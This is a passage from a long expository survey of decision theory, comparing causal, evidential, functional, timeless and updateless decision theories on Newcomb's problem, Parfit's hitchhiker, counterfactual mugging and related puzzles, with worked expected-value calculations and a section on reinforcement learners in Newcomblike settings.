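| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the $1,000 | Keep the $1,000 | Pay |
| Gum-chewing gene | Avoid gum | Chew gum | Chew gum |

### Newcomb's problem and the copy

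In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision function to the agent's act and to the predictor's forecast. The chance that box B is full becomes 99% if the agent sets the function to "one box" and 1% if it sets the function to "both boxes".

Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has one of $11,000, so the agent takes one. An evidential agent gets the same figures by treating its choice as evidence about the prediction. The FDT agent gets them because it believes that the predictor has modelled its decision function, and it would ignore a correlation that had no such basis.

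An agent that reasons like this can be almost sure it will take one box, and therefore that box B contains the million. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this confidence doesn't lead it to change its mind and take both boxes, because it evaluates that option by supposing that its function returns "both boxes". Under that supposition box B is probably empty, however confident the agent is that the box is in fact full.

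Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) also reject the dominance argument for two-boxing. A causal theorist compares the two acts while holding the forecast fixed. FDT's proponents compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336. If we instead hold fixed the link between the forecast and the decision, switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer. Each way of supposing that the agent had acted differently has its own notion of dominance, so they think dominance can't settle which way is right. This removes a neutral argument for CDT but doesn't supply one for FDT, and the two sides still disagree about what to hold fixed.

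Yudkowsky has an argument that depends less on that choice, because it concerns beliefs the agent can test. Suppose the predictor has filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games. A causal agent that has not yet predicted its own decision may put the chance that box B is full at 63%, whichever button it presses. Someone then adds a third button, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that returns $500 if box B is full. The agent expects the bet to earn 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so it presses the button. The predictor foresaw that the agent would take both boxes and left box B empty, so the agent loses its $100.

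A causal agent can avoid this mistake if it works out what it will choose before it calculates. A timeless agent doesn't need to, because it pairs each button with the forecast that would go with it. Yudkowsky adds that a timeless agent that tried a different option once, out of curiosity, would get the result it had predicted. A causal agent that took one box "just once" would find a million dollars where it had expected nothing.

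When the agent plays against an exact copy of itself, the function has an arrow to each player's move. With the payoffs used by Soares and Fallenstein, setting the function to "cooperate" gives the agent 2 and setting it to "defect" gives the agent 1, because the copy makes the same move. The agent therefore cooperates, even though it doesn't care about the copy's payoff.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to agents that think alike without being copies. Suppose that ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. Causal agents who know that the others are also causal agents will stay at home unless they expect the other nine to vote. FDT agents recognise that all ten are working through the same question, so they vote. The result depends on all ten running the same function, which is much easier to establish for programs than for people.

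### The hitchhiker in the city

A hitchhiker that has reached the city knows the driver rescued it. Causal and evidential agents take the rescue as given, so paying her only costs them $1,000. An FDT agent in the same position chooses what its decision function returns when it finds itself in the city. In its model, that output affects both whether it pays on arrival and the driver's judgement in the desert, which determines whether it arrives.

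Paying therefore has an expected value of −$10,990 and keeping the money −$990,000, so the FDT agent pays. Any of the agents would have reached these figures in the desert, when deciding whether to rewrite itself. The FDT agent reaches them after the rescue, without having made itself a promise or rewritten itself. In Arbital's version, the agent, safe in the city, concludes that if it had not chosen to pay, it would have died in the desert.

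The same calculation makes an FDT agent leave the thousand dollars behind when it sees two full transparent boxes. Leaving the thousand is worth $990,010 and taking it is worth $11,000, the same values as for an agent deciding a day ahead. Although the agent can see a million dollars in box B, it evaluates taking both boxes by imagining that box B is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this seems odd, but argue that an agent inclined to take both boxes on seeing them full will find box B empty 99 times out of 100.

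This defence appeals to how well each kind of agent does on average. Those who think a choice should be judged by its effects in the agent's actual situation will reject the defence, for the reasons Schwarz gave about the blackmailer who asks for a dollar.

### Why the theory recommends chewing gum

In the gum problem, an arrow runs from the decision function to whether the agent chews gum, but no arrow runs from the function to the gene. Setting the function's output to "chew" or "avoid" therefore does not change g, the probability of having the gene.

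- Chew gum: chance of dying = 0.89 × g + 0.08 × (1 − g)
- Avoid gum: chance of dying = 0.99 × g + 0.11 × (1 − g)

If g is one half, these come to 48.5% and 55%. The agent chews gum, as a causal agent does. An evidential agent avoids it, because people who chew gum die far more often overall.

The gene does correlate with the choice, however, and it may do so by affecting how people decide, which might seem to link it to the decision function after all. Yudkowsky points out that if everyone followed CDT, everyone who had read the study would chew gum, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. For the correlation to persist, carriers and non-carriers must decide differently. So he supposes that non-carriers use an evidential rule, which returns "avoid gum", and that carriers use some other rule, X, which returns "chew gum".

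In his graph, the gene determines which of the two rules a person runs. It doesn't affect what either rule returns, and neither rule affects who has the gene. If X returned "avoid gum", every carrier would avoid gum, and 99% of them would die instead of 89%. Avoiding gum would also stop being evidence that a person lacked the gene, since carriers and non-carriers would behave alike.

A carrier who thinks "if I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" is therefore making a mistake much like Bob's. The carrier imagines changing their own answer while every other carrier, running the same rule, still chews gum.

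Yudkowsky and Soares treat the smoking problem differently. They suppose that the condition that causes cancer also gives a person a taste for smoking, and that the agent can't tell which tastes it has. If p is its probability of having the condition, then there is a probability p that the algorithm's output for an agent that enjoys smoking determines what the agent does. Smoking is worth $1,000 to such an agent, so the expected value of "smoke" is higher by p × $1,000. They give this result little weight because the problem requires agents that are ignorant of their own desires, and they recommend that philosophers stop using it.

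Both treatments conflict with another of the theory's assumptions, that the agent knows its own algorithm. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the agent begins by taking into account the initial state of its computation. That state should already include anything the agent's choice could reveal about its genes or upbringing, so the choice gives it no new evidence about them. People lack this self-knowledge, and Arbital lists as an open problem how to state the theory for an agent that doesn't fully know its own algorithm.

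### Acting as one would have rewritten oneself to act

A causal agent with a day's notice pays to become a one-boxer because the rewrite affects both what it will do and what the predictor will expect. An FDT agent already takes both effects into account when the boxes are in front of it. It would take one box anyway, so it has no reason to pay for the rewrite.

An FDT agent also doesn't need to know about the problem in advance. A causal agent that can bind itself can do as well as an FDT agent if it hears about the problem in time, but it does worse if it learns which problem it faces only after the predictor has finished. For the same reason, in retro blackmail, where the researcher works from the agent's original source code, an FDT agent accepts the patch, while a causal agent would pay to avoid it.

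Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an FDT agent that has just received a blackmail letter might want to switch briefly to CDT. The blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of paying costs $1,000 every time, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. The agent therefore refuses, even though it can tell from the letter that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost it the full million. It also does not want to switch to CDT, because it evaluates switching in the same way. If its algorithm were one that gave in on receiving such letters, it would attract more of them.

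FDT removes the incentive to self-modify, but an FDT agent can still lose when a prediction goes wrong, just as a bound agent can. A causal agent that had bound itself to refuse would lose the same million, but it would at least wish at that moment that it were free, whereas the FDT agent would choose the loss again.

### Decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky also argues in the 2010 paper that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems, which he calls decision-determined. A problem is decision-determined if the process that sets the payoff uses nothing about the agent except the sort of choice it makes in decisions it actually faces during the problem. The process can involve chance, and it can use the agent's choice before the agent makes it. It cannot use the agent's name, its genes or the reasoning that led to the choice.

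Newcomb's problem qualifies, because the predictor cares only about how many boxes the agent will take. The version Nozick published does not quite qualify, because his predictor also leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. A problem in which the predictor rewards people for choosing alphabetically does not qualify either. Yudkowsky regards excluding such problems as the point of the definition, because doing badly in one does not show any fault in an agent's choices.

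A problem may not be decision-determined even if everyone who made the same choice got the same result. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B. Everyone who took A was ill for a week, and everyone who took B was ill for a month. But everyone who took B had a gene that made them react badly to it, and people without the gene would have been ill for only a day if they had taken B. The outcome of taking B depends on the gene, so the problem is not decision-determined.

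This class includes a narrower one, action-determined problems, in which the payoff depends only on what the agent has actually done so far. Yudkowsky holds that no rule can beat CDT on these. The disagreement is about the rest of the class, in which others respond to a choice before the agent makes it.

To examine them, Yudkowsky invents an agent called Gloria. She knows exactly how each sort of choice leads to payoffs in any decision-determined problem, and she always makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. By construction, no agent does better than Gloria on these problems. The argument then runs as follows:

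1. On a decision-determined problem, two algorithms that always make the same choices earn the same payoffs.
2. An agent that is comparing algorithms in advance, and cares only about payoffs, will rank them by the choices they make.
3. If it compares them before anyone has responded to its choice, a causal agent counts that response among the effects of the rewrite. It therefore ranks choices as Gloria does.
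4. An evidential agent that looks ahead also compares the payoffs of agents with each algorithm, and gets the same ranking.
5. When a timeless agent knows how the problem works, it makes Gloria's choices. Both of the other agents would therefore choose to imitate it.

In the third step of the argument, Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent that resolves to do whatever Gloria would do on every such problem from now on, and concludes that it turns itself wholly into Gloria. But a causal agent has no reason to apply the resolution to predictions that someone has already made, or will make from an old copy of its code, so it becomes Son-of-CDT instead. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes the result more accurately as "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

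The fifth step depends on a premise that holds by definition for Gloria but not for TDT. Gloria knows which payoffs go with which choices. A timeless agent has to work this out from a graph, and it matches her only if the graph is right. Yudkowsky says he has never seen a formal method for comparing the expected utilities of two decision algorithms, so the argument has to proceed one problem at a time.

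The class may be smaller than it first appears. Yudkowsky presents Parfit's hitchhiker as the most natural reason to care about decisions that others can foresee. But his definition, read strictly, excludes it, because an agent left in the desert never chooses whether to pay the driver. To include it, the definition would have to let payoffs depend on what the agent would do in situations that may never arise.

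A reader's comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a case in which even an agent using TDT wants to change its rule. The agent must submit a program to play a one-off prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Each TDT program knows what the agent submitted, but is as likely to be playing another TDT program as the submitted one.

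If the agent submits a causal program, its opponent expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The opponent cooperates, the causal program defects, and the agent gets 6. If the agent submits a TDT program, everyone cooperates and the agent gets 5. It should therefore submit the causal program, whichever theory it follows. If it had to play directly and could rewrite itself first, it would stop using TDT.

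Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the class for which he had claimed the result, because the TDT opponents respond to how the other player's choice depends on theirs, not just to the choice itself. The reply is consistent with the definition, but it limits what TDT achieves. The excluded opponents are other TDT agents, which an agent would meet more often as more agents adopted the theory.

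### What each version leaves unspecified

The 2010 paper on TDT sets out the graph and describes the procedure in words. Yudkowsky postponed the formal algorithm to add further steps, and the paper never gives it. It also doesn't explain how to assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations; Yudkowsky suggests asking a human mathematician for these. The blog post lists other gaps, such as how to draw the graph when one computation reasons about another without simulating it. According to Arbital, it is doubtful whether TDT's graphs can represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

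An agent can use FDT's explicit formula only if it already has the graph G. In each of the four cases, whoever describes the case supplies the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares had hoped to do without one. Their first formula uses an operation called "true", which would take any mathematical statement and work out how things would be if it held. They could not define this operation, so they required the graph as an input. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the other arrows that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

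Levinstein and Soares (2020) brought FDT to an academic philosophy journal with *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They define the theory using subjunctive dependence, which means that implementations of the same function give identical results, even in imagined situations, for logical rather than causal reasons. This covers exact copies well, but a predictor with a rough model of the agent doesn't compute quite the same function, and the definition alone doesn't determine how much her forecast should change when the agent imagines a different output.

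"Cheating Death in Damascus", by Levinstein and Soares, takes its title from an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds Death waiting for him there. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be in Aleppo if its decision function returns "flee" and in Damascus if it returns "stay". Since it would die either way, it stays and saves the $1,000.

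A causal agent has trouble settling on either city, because the surer it becomes that it will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it would refuse to pay $1 for a random coin that Death could not predict. Choosing by the coin would give it a 50% chance of survival, but it already calculates as if its chance were at least that good, even though it knows it will certainly die without the coin. Levinstein and Soares present new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT, including one in which the best action is causally dominated, and argue that FDT handles them all.

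The versions also differ over what the agent chooses. In the formula above, it chooses an action for the observation it has just made. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they would rather have it choose a policy covering every possible observation, and then look up what it has seen. Arbital writes FDT in that form:

Q(s) = (argmax_π Σ U(o) × P("Q = π" ▷ o))(s)

Here Q is the agent's whole decision algorithm, s is what it senses, and π is a policy. P("Q = π" ▷ o) is the probability of outcome o if we suppose that Q returns π. The agent finds the best policy and applies it to s. Nobody has a general method for calculating what follows from such a supposition, which is the same problem as the missing graph. Yudkowsky and Soares used single actions rather than policies because single actions are easier to explain and because, as far as they could tell, the difference matters only in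 some problems with several agents.

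## Updateless decision theory: choosing a whole policy in advance

An agent can know that a prediction depends on its algorithm but ignore the connection once it learns that the prediction will not benefit it. It may then refuse a deal that it would have committed to accept the day before. Wei Dai designed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 to prevent this. An updateless agent judges its options by its prior, the beliefs it had before it observed anything.

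### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) described a deal of this kind, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version with smaller sums. Omega, a powerful being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin.

- If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10.
- If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after heads. If so, Omega gives the agent $100, and otherwise it gives nothing.

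The agent knows these rules. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the $10.

Before the toss, the agent would have compared two policies:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45
- Refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Paying is better by $45. But an agent that has seen heads gives tails a probability of zero. Paying now costs $10 and gains nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing.

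An agent that also reasons about its algorithm may recognise that Omega would have examined the same algorithm after tails. But if it has updated on seeing heads, it multiplies the $100 by a probability of zero and still refuses to pay. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined. Read literally, FDT's formula recommends paying, because it doesn't take the observation as given. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025), an online essay, describes this as slightly unclear, because the general definition of expected utility in the FDT paper does include the observation.

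The case is harder to accept than Parfit's hitchhiker because the hitchhiker who pays has already been rescued, whereas an agent that pays Omega has received nothing and never will. Nesov rules out two possible consolations by stipulating that the offer will not come again and that, if there are parallel worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them.

With advance notice, the agent could sign a contract that fines it more than $10 for refusing. LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work appeared, has an overview of UDT that sets out when each kind of agent would bind itself:

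| When the agent gets the chance | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega scans it to make a simulation | Binds itself | Binds itself |
| After the scan, before it learns how the coin landed | Declines | Binds itself |
| After it sees heads | Declines | Declines |

In the middle row, the causal agent treats the simulation's answer as settled, so it expects binding itself to cost 0.5 × $10 = $5 on average and gain nothing. The evidential agent treats its choice as evidence of what the simulation does, so it still values the contract at $45.

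Either agent might pay after seeing heads if it suspected that it was the simulation. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent after heads or the simulated one after tails, and it cares about the real agent's money in both cases. Paying is then worth $45 again.

### Should the agent pay?

Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about this. One imagined Omega turning up to apologise and explain that it would have handed over the prize if its simulation of the reader had agreed to pay. Anyone who heard this would wish they were the sort of person who pays. Another reader objected that the coin has already landed the other way, so no prize is available.

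A third reader offered a more ordinary case. Two $100 lottery tickets are left, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so a neighbour buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Some readers would repay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 on average when he bought it. But people have other reasons to repay a neighbour, such as encouraging future favours. The story also doesn't say that he would have kept the winnings if you were someone who wouldn't repay him for a losing ticket.

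According to LessWrong's page on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers. Regular offers change the problem. Paying today could cause Omega to give the agent money later, so even a causal agent might pay.

In a symmetric version, Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $100 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $90 after either result, and one that always refuses gets nothing. A willingness to pay can therefore be profitable in every outcome. But an agent that cares only about what can still happen can consistently refuse in the original case, where paying leaves it poorer.

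The best policy also depends on whom the agent expected to meet. One comment introduces No-mega, who rewards exactly those who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose this reward is also $100, and let p be the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. A policy of paying is worth $45 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth $100 × p. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. An updateless agent must still count No-mega after Omega appears, because its answer to Omega also determines what No-mega would have given it.

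In discussing the transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational for an agent to bind itself to an act, it should also be rational for the agent to behave predictably as if it had done so. Defenders of CDT reject this inference, as they do for the hitchhiker, but UDT makes it a general rule.

### Dai's first rule

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) considers a program, S, that has to choose its output. S can read its source code, and its input, X, contains all its memories and sensory data. The question is what would follow if S returned the output Y when given X.

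Any program that calls S, or an equivalent subroutine, with input X would receive Y. Dai treats the physical world as a program with S running somewhere inside it. Since the agent may not know which program describes its world, it considers many possible programs.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of an output as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a complete account of how all these programs run, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X. The agent returns the Y with the highest total. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and does not specify how it works, because he had no general way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

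This first version of the theory is now known as UDT 1.0. Demski and colleagues give it a shorter formula:

π*(o) = argmaxₐ Eₚ(u | π*(o) = a)

The symbols have these meanings:

- o is what the agent has observed, and a is an available action.
- π* is the agent's policy, so π*(o) is what it does on observing o.
- u is the agent's utility.
- Eₚ is the expected value according to the agent's prior, p.

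EDT conditions on the agent having observed o and taking action a. UDT 1.0 conditions only on the hypothesis that the agent would respond to o with a, and leaves open whether o happens.

In counterfactual mugging, Dai's agent considers two runs of one program, S, one for each side of the coin. In the heads run, Omega asks S for $10. In the tails run, Omega predicts what S would have returned after heads, and gives it $100 if the prediction is "pay". Each run has a prior probability of one half, so the agent pays when the coin lands heads. Omega needn't predict perfectly, because paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of receiving the $100 after tails by more than ten percentage points.

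Demski and colleagues compare this to a utilitarian adding up the welfare of different people. The agent that sees heads gives up $10 so that the agent it would have been after tails can get $100.

### Responding to evidence without updating

An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, because its policy can prescribe a different action for each observation. In most situations, the best policy is to act just as an agent that updates would.

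Dai illustrates this with an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic formula scores its predictions. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent's next prediction affects its score only in orderings of the balls that begin with red. Four of the remaining nine balls are red there, so the best prediction is 4/9, the same probability that ordinary updating gives. The agent can reach this answer without setting the probability of the other orderings to zero.

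Counterfactual mugging is different because the agent's response to heads affects what happens after tails. Demski and colleagues show how much this matters with a version in which the coin may be biased. Every degree of bias is equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the toss that counts.

Suppose that after tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done after heads and the same practice tosses. Let h be the probability of heads in light of those tosses. Paying is then worth

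$100 × (1 − h) − $10 × h

which is positive if h is below 10/11. The agent should therefore use the evidence, and refuse if the coin seems to land heads almost every time.

Omega might instead give the $100 after tails with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all possible sets of practice tosses. For any one set, paying gains 0.5 × $100 = $50 and costs at most $10, both weighted by the chance of seeing that set. So the agent pays regardless of the practice tosses. It lets them affect its choice only when Omega's prediction also takes them into account.

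### Two buttons

UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, but the best response to one observation can depend on how the agent responds to others. Dai noticed and corrected this fault in 2010.

In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases the agent's memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it will get $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each.

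The agent is told that it is on its second turn and looks for the best response to that information. Let r be the prior probability that it pressed red on the first turn, and suppose it treats its two choices as independent.

- Green: $10 × (1 − r)
- Red: $5 × r

Red is better if r is above two-thirds. The same calculation applies on the first turn, so an agent that expects itself to press red can do so both times, confirming its expectation and getting $5 instead of $10. This could not happen if the experimenter didn't say which turn it was, because the agent would have the same observation both times and UDT 1.0 would choose green as its response to both.

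An agent doesn't always do better by believing that its copies will choose as it does. Suppose that two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 only if they choose differently. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will make the same choice, both options look worthless. If it assumes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both look equally good, so it might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

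### UDT 1.1

Dai's corrected version, UDT 1.1, chooses all the responses together:

π* = argmax_π Eₚ(u | π* = π)

Here π is a complete policy. The agent finds the one that is best by its prior and takes the action it lists for what the agent has observed. With the buttons, it compares four policies:

| First turn | Second turn | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Red | Red | $5 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
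| Red | Green | $0 |

An updateless agent chooses green for both turns, whatever it previously expected itself to do. The numbered copies also succeed. Two policies tie for best, "1 takes A and 2 takes B" and the reverse, but both copies break the tie the same way because they run the same program.

McAllister points out that this calculation doesn't use the agent's observations. The agent can do it once, store the best policy, and never calculate an expected utility again. But the number of policies grows quickly with the number of possible observations. With two actions and ten possible observations, UDT 1.0 compares two options at each decision, whereas UDT 1.1 has to compare 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. Demski and colleagues think it unrealistic for a powerful agent to choose its whole policy in one computation.

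Dai's theory shares the approach of Meacham's committal decision theory (later called cohesive decision theory) and adds the idea that the agent is choosing the output of a program, wherever that program runs.

An updateless agent will sometimes carry out a threat that has failed. In an example from LessWrong's overview, Alice says that she will beat Bob up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Retaliating now would only cost her more, so CDT advises her to let it go. Suppose that a theft costs her L, that retaliating costs her C, and that a policy of retaliating lowers the chance of a theft from p to q. Her expected loss is p × L if she never retaliates and q × (L + C) if she always does. Retaliating is the better policy if

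(p − q) × L > q × C

If this was true according to her prior, UDT requires her to retaliate even though Bob was not deterred. Gauthier's test for keeping to a plan would rule out retaliating, because carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than if she had never made it.

### The guard and the inmate

The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares published also chooses one response at a time. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a game in which this matters. Someone copies a deterministic agent, then randomly makes one of the two programs a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role, and they play a prisoner's dilemma without communicating. The inmate's payoff comes first in each cell:

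| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard always gets 1 more than an inmate would in the same position, but the incentives are the same as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If neither program learned its role, both would have the same observation, and FDT would recommend cooperating.

Once the agents learn their roles, FDT treats their decisions as separate. Its graph has one node for what the function returns on observing "guard" and another for what it returns on observing "inmate", and a guard sets only the first. Let p be the probability that the inmate cooperates, which does not depend on what the guard does.

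- Cooperate: 4 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 8p − 4
- Defect: 6 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 6p

For the guard, defecting is better by 4 − 2p, which is at least 2. The inmate's figures are 8p − 5 for cooperating and 6p − 1 for defecting, so defecting is better by the same amount. Both defect, so the guard gets 0 and the inmate gets −1.

Before the roles are known, an agent can compare complete policies. It is equally likely to become either player, and its copy follows the same policy:

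| As guard | As inmate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −0.5 |

UDT 1.1 chooses to cooperate in both roles. An agent that expected to follow the published version of FDT would give up as much as 4 units of utility to commit to UDT 1.1's policy instead. By that version of FDT's own calculation, the agent should stop using FDT before this game, much as a causal agent should stop using CDT before Newcomb's problem.

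A defender might say that the graph is missing a link, since the same program produces both responses. The essay considers adding a shared computation with arrows to both points. This doesn't help, because FDT sets the point for its own response and erases every arrow into it, including the new one. The two responses can't depend directly on each other either, because a function can consistently return one answer for guards and another for inmates.

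UDT 1.0 doesn't erase any arrows, so it does better here if its prior links the roles. By the payoffs above, it cooperates in either role if it assigns a probability above 5/7 to the two programs acting alike, while UDT 1.1 doesn't need such a belief to cooperate.

A reader replied that the policy version of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, avoids the problem. The essay's author agreed and added a correction. The game therefore shows a fault in FDT's published formula, and in UDT 1.0 if its prior doesn't link the roles, but not in the versions of these theories that choose whole policies.

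### Choosing a rule and setting aside what one has seen

UDT changes the usual calculation in two ways that are easy to confuse. The agent chooses a policy instead of a single act, and it doesn't update its probabilities on what it observes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, by MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, shows that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed itself to act in advance.

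Their graphs give each ordinary fact a second point, which represents the mechanism that produces it. The mechanism behind the agent's act is its decision rule, and an accurate forecast depends on that rule. Consider a causal agent that sees two full transparent boxes:

| | Takes the full boxes as given | Does not take them as given |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an act | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |
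| Chooses a rule | Takes both boxes | Leaves the thousand |

If the agent chooses a rule but takes the full boxes as given, the million is already certain, so a rule of taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. If the agent sets aside what it sees but still chooses an act, it assigns a fixed probability to box B being full, and taking both again looks better by $1,000. Only an agent that both sets aside what it sees and chooses a rule counts the rule's effect on the forecast, and so compares $990,010 with $11,000.

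The same graphs separate these changes from the question of what the agent's choice affects. A causal agent considers only physical effects. A functional agent also counts logical ones, such as what follows if every copy of its program chooses differently. Combining each view with updating or not updating gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
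|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent case, FDT's answer comes entirely from not updating, since updateless CDT gives the same answer using only ordinary physical causes. Against a copy, not updating makes no difference because neither player observes anything. The answer there depends on whether the agent thinks its choice of rule also determines the copy's rule. Under updateless CDT, it does not, because changing one machine has no physical effect on the other.

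Updateless EDT agrees with FDT on all three problems and is easier to apply, because it needs only statistics on how agents with different rules have fared. For updateless CDT, an experimenter could in principle assign rules to similar agents at random and record the results. FDT still lacks a comparable method for identifying the logical links it relies on. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on cases such as the smoking problem, which some philosophers consider poorly defined.

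UDT is hard to place in the table. According to LessWrong's overview, Soares has said that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of causal graphs and instead hopes to get the right answers by ordinary conditioning on uncertain mathematical facts. MacDermott and colleagues think the two theories are nevertheless meant to involve the same kind of dependence, but neither has a formal definition complete enough to settle the matter. They also can't distinguish UDT 1.0 from UDT 1.1, because their analysis covers only problems with a single decision and treats FDT as choosing the whole rule.

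### What learning programs do

A program that learns by trial and reward can also evaluate either single actions or whole policies. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which, careful driving may look clearly better. But once they know that the car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, so the result of one careful day doesn't show how well a policy of always driving carefully would do.

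Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor knows p. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, while taking both pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise.

- Average reward for taking one box: 10p
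- Average reward for taking both: 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5
- Average reward for the whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one at every value of p, but the policy earns more as p rises. A learner that keeps trying both actions sees only the first two figures. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. The only ratifiable policy here is to take both boxes, which earns 5 instead of 10. A learner that stops exploring too soon could settle on one box, but only because it never found out that taking both earns more.

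Some learners can't settle on a policy. In a game based on Death in Damascus, Death knows the agent's probabilities but not its final choice. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and only occasionally tries the other, can't reach that policy.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that evaluates policies directly. Infra-Bayesian agents can consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and choose the policy with the best worst case. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor with accuracy α reads its policy and forecasts one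 box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

The expected payoff rises with p, the probability of taking one box, if 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, where α is the predictor's accuracy. This means α must be above 0.55, which is also the threshold Lewis's formula gives. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below.

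This agent had nothing to learn, however, because the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The experiment confirms that a program can calculate the best policy when it knows how its policy affects the prediction, but doesn't test whether a program could discover that effect for itself. Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies that do involve learning. In most of them, the learner assigns values directly to policies and generally comes to choose the one with the highest evidential expected utility.

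## Must a good decision theory recommend itself?

Defenders of TDT, FDT and UDT criticise CDT and EDT because agents who follow those two theories sometimes want to switch to another rule. This counts against CDT and EDT only if a good decision theory has to recommend itself, which many philosophers doubt.

### What self-recommendation requires

For Skyrms, whether a rule recommends itself depends on the "world", by which he meant the sequence of decision problems the agent will face. Meacham makes the idea exact with the complete strategies that his cohesive rule also uses. We rank these strategies from a perspective, which is a set of credences together with a utility function. A decision rule then picks out two groups of strategies:

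- those that describe how an agent following the rule might act
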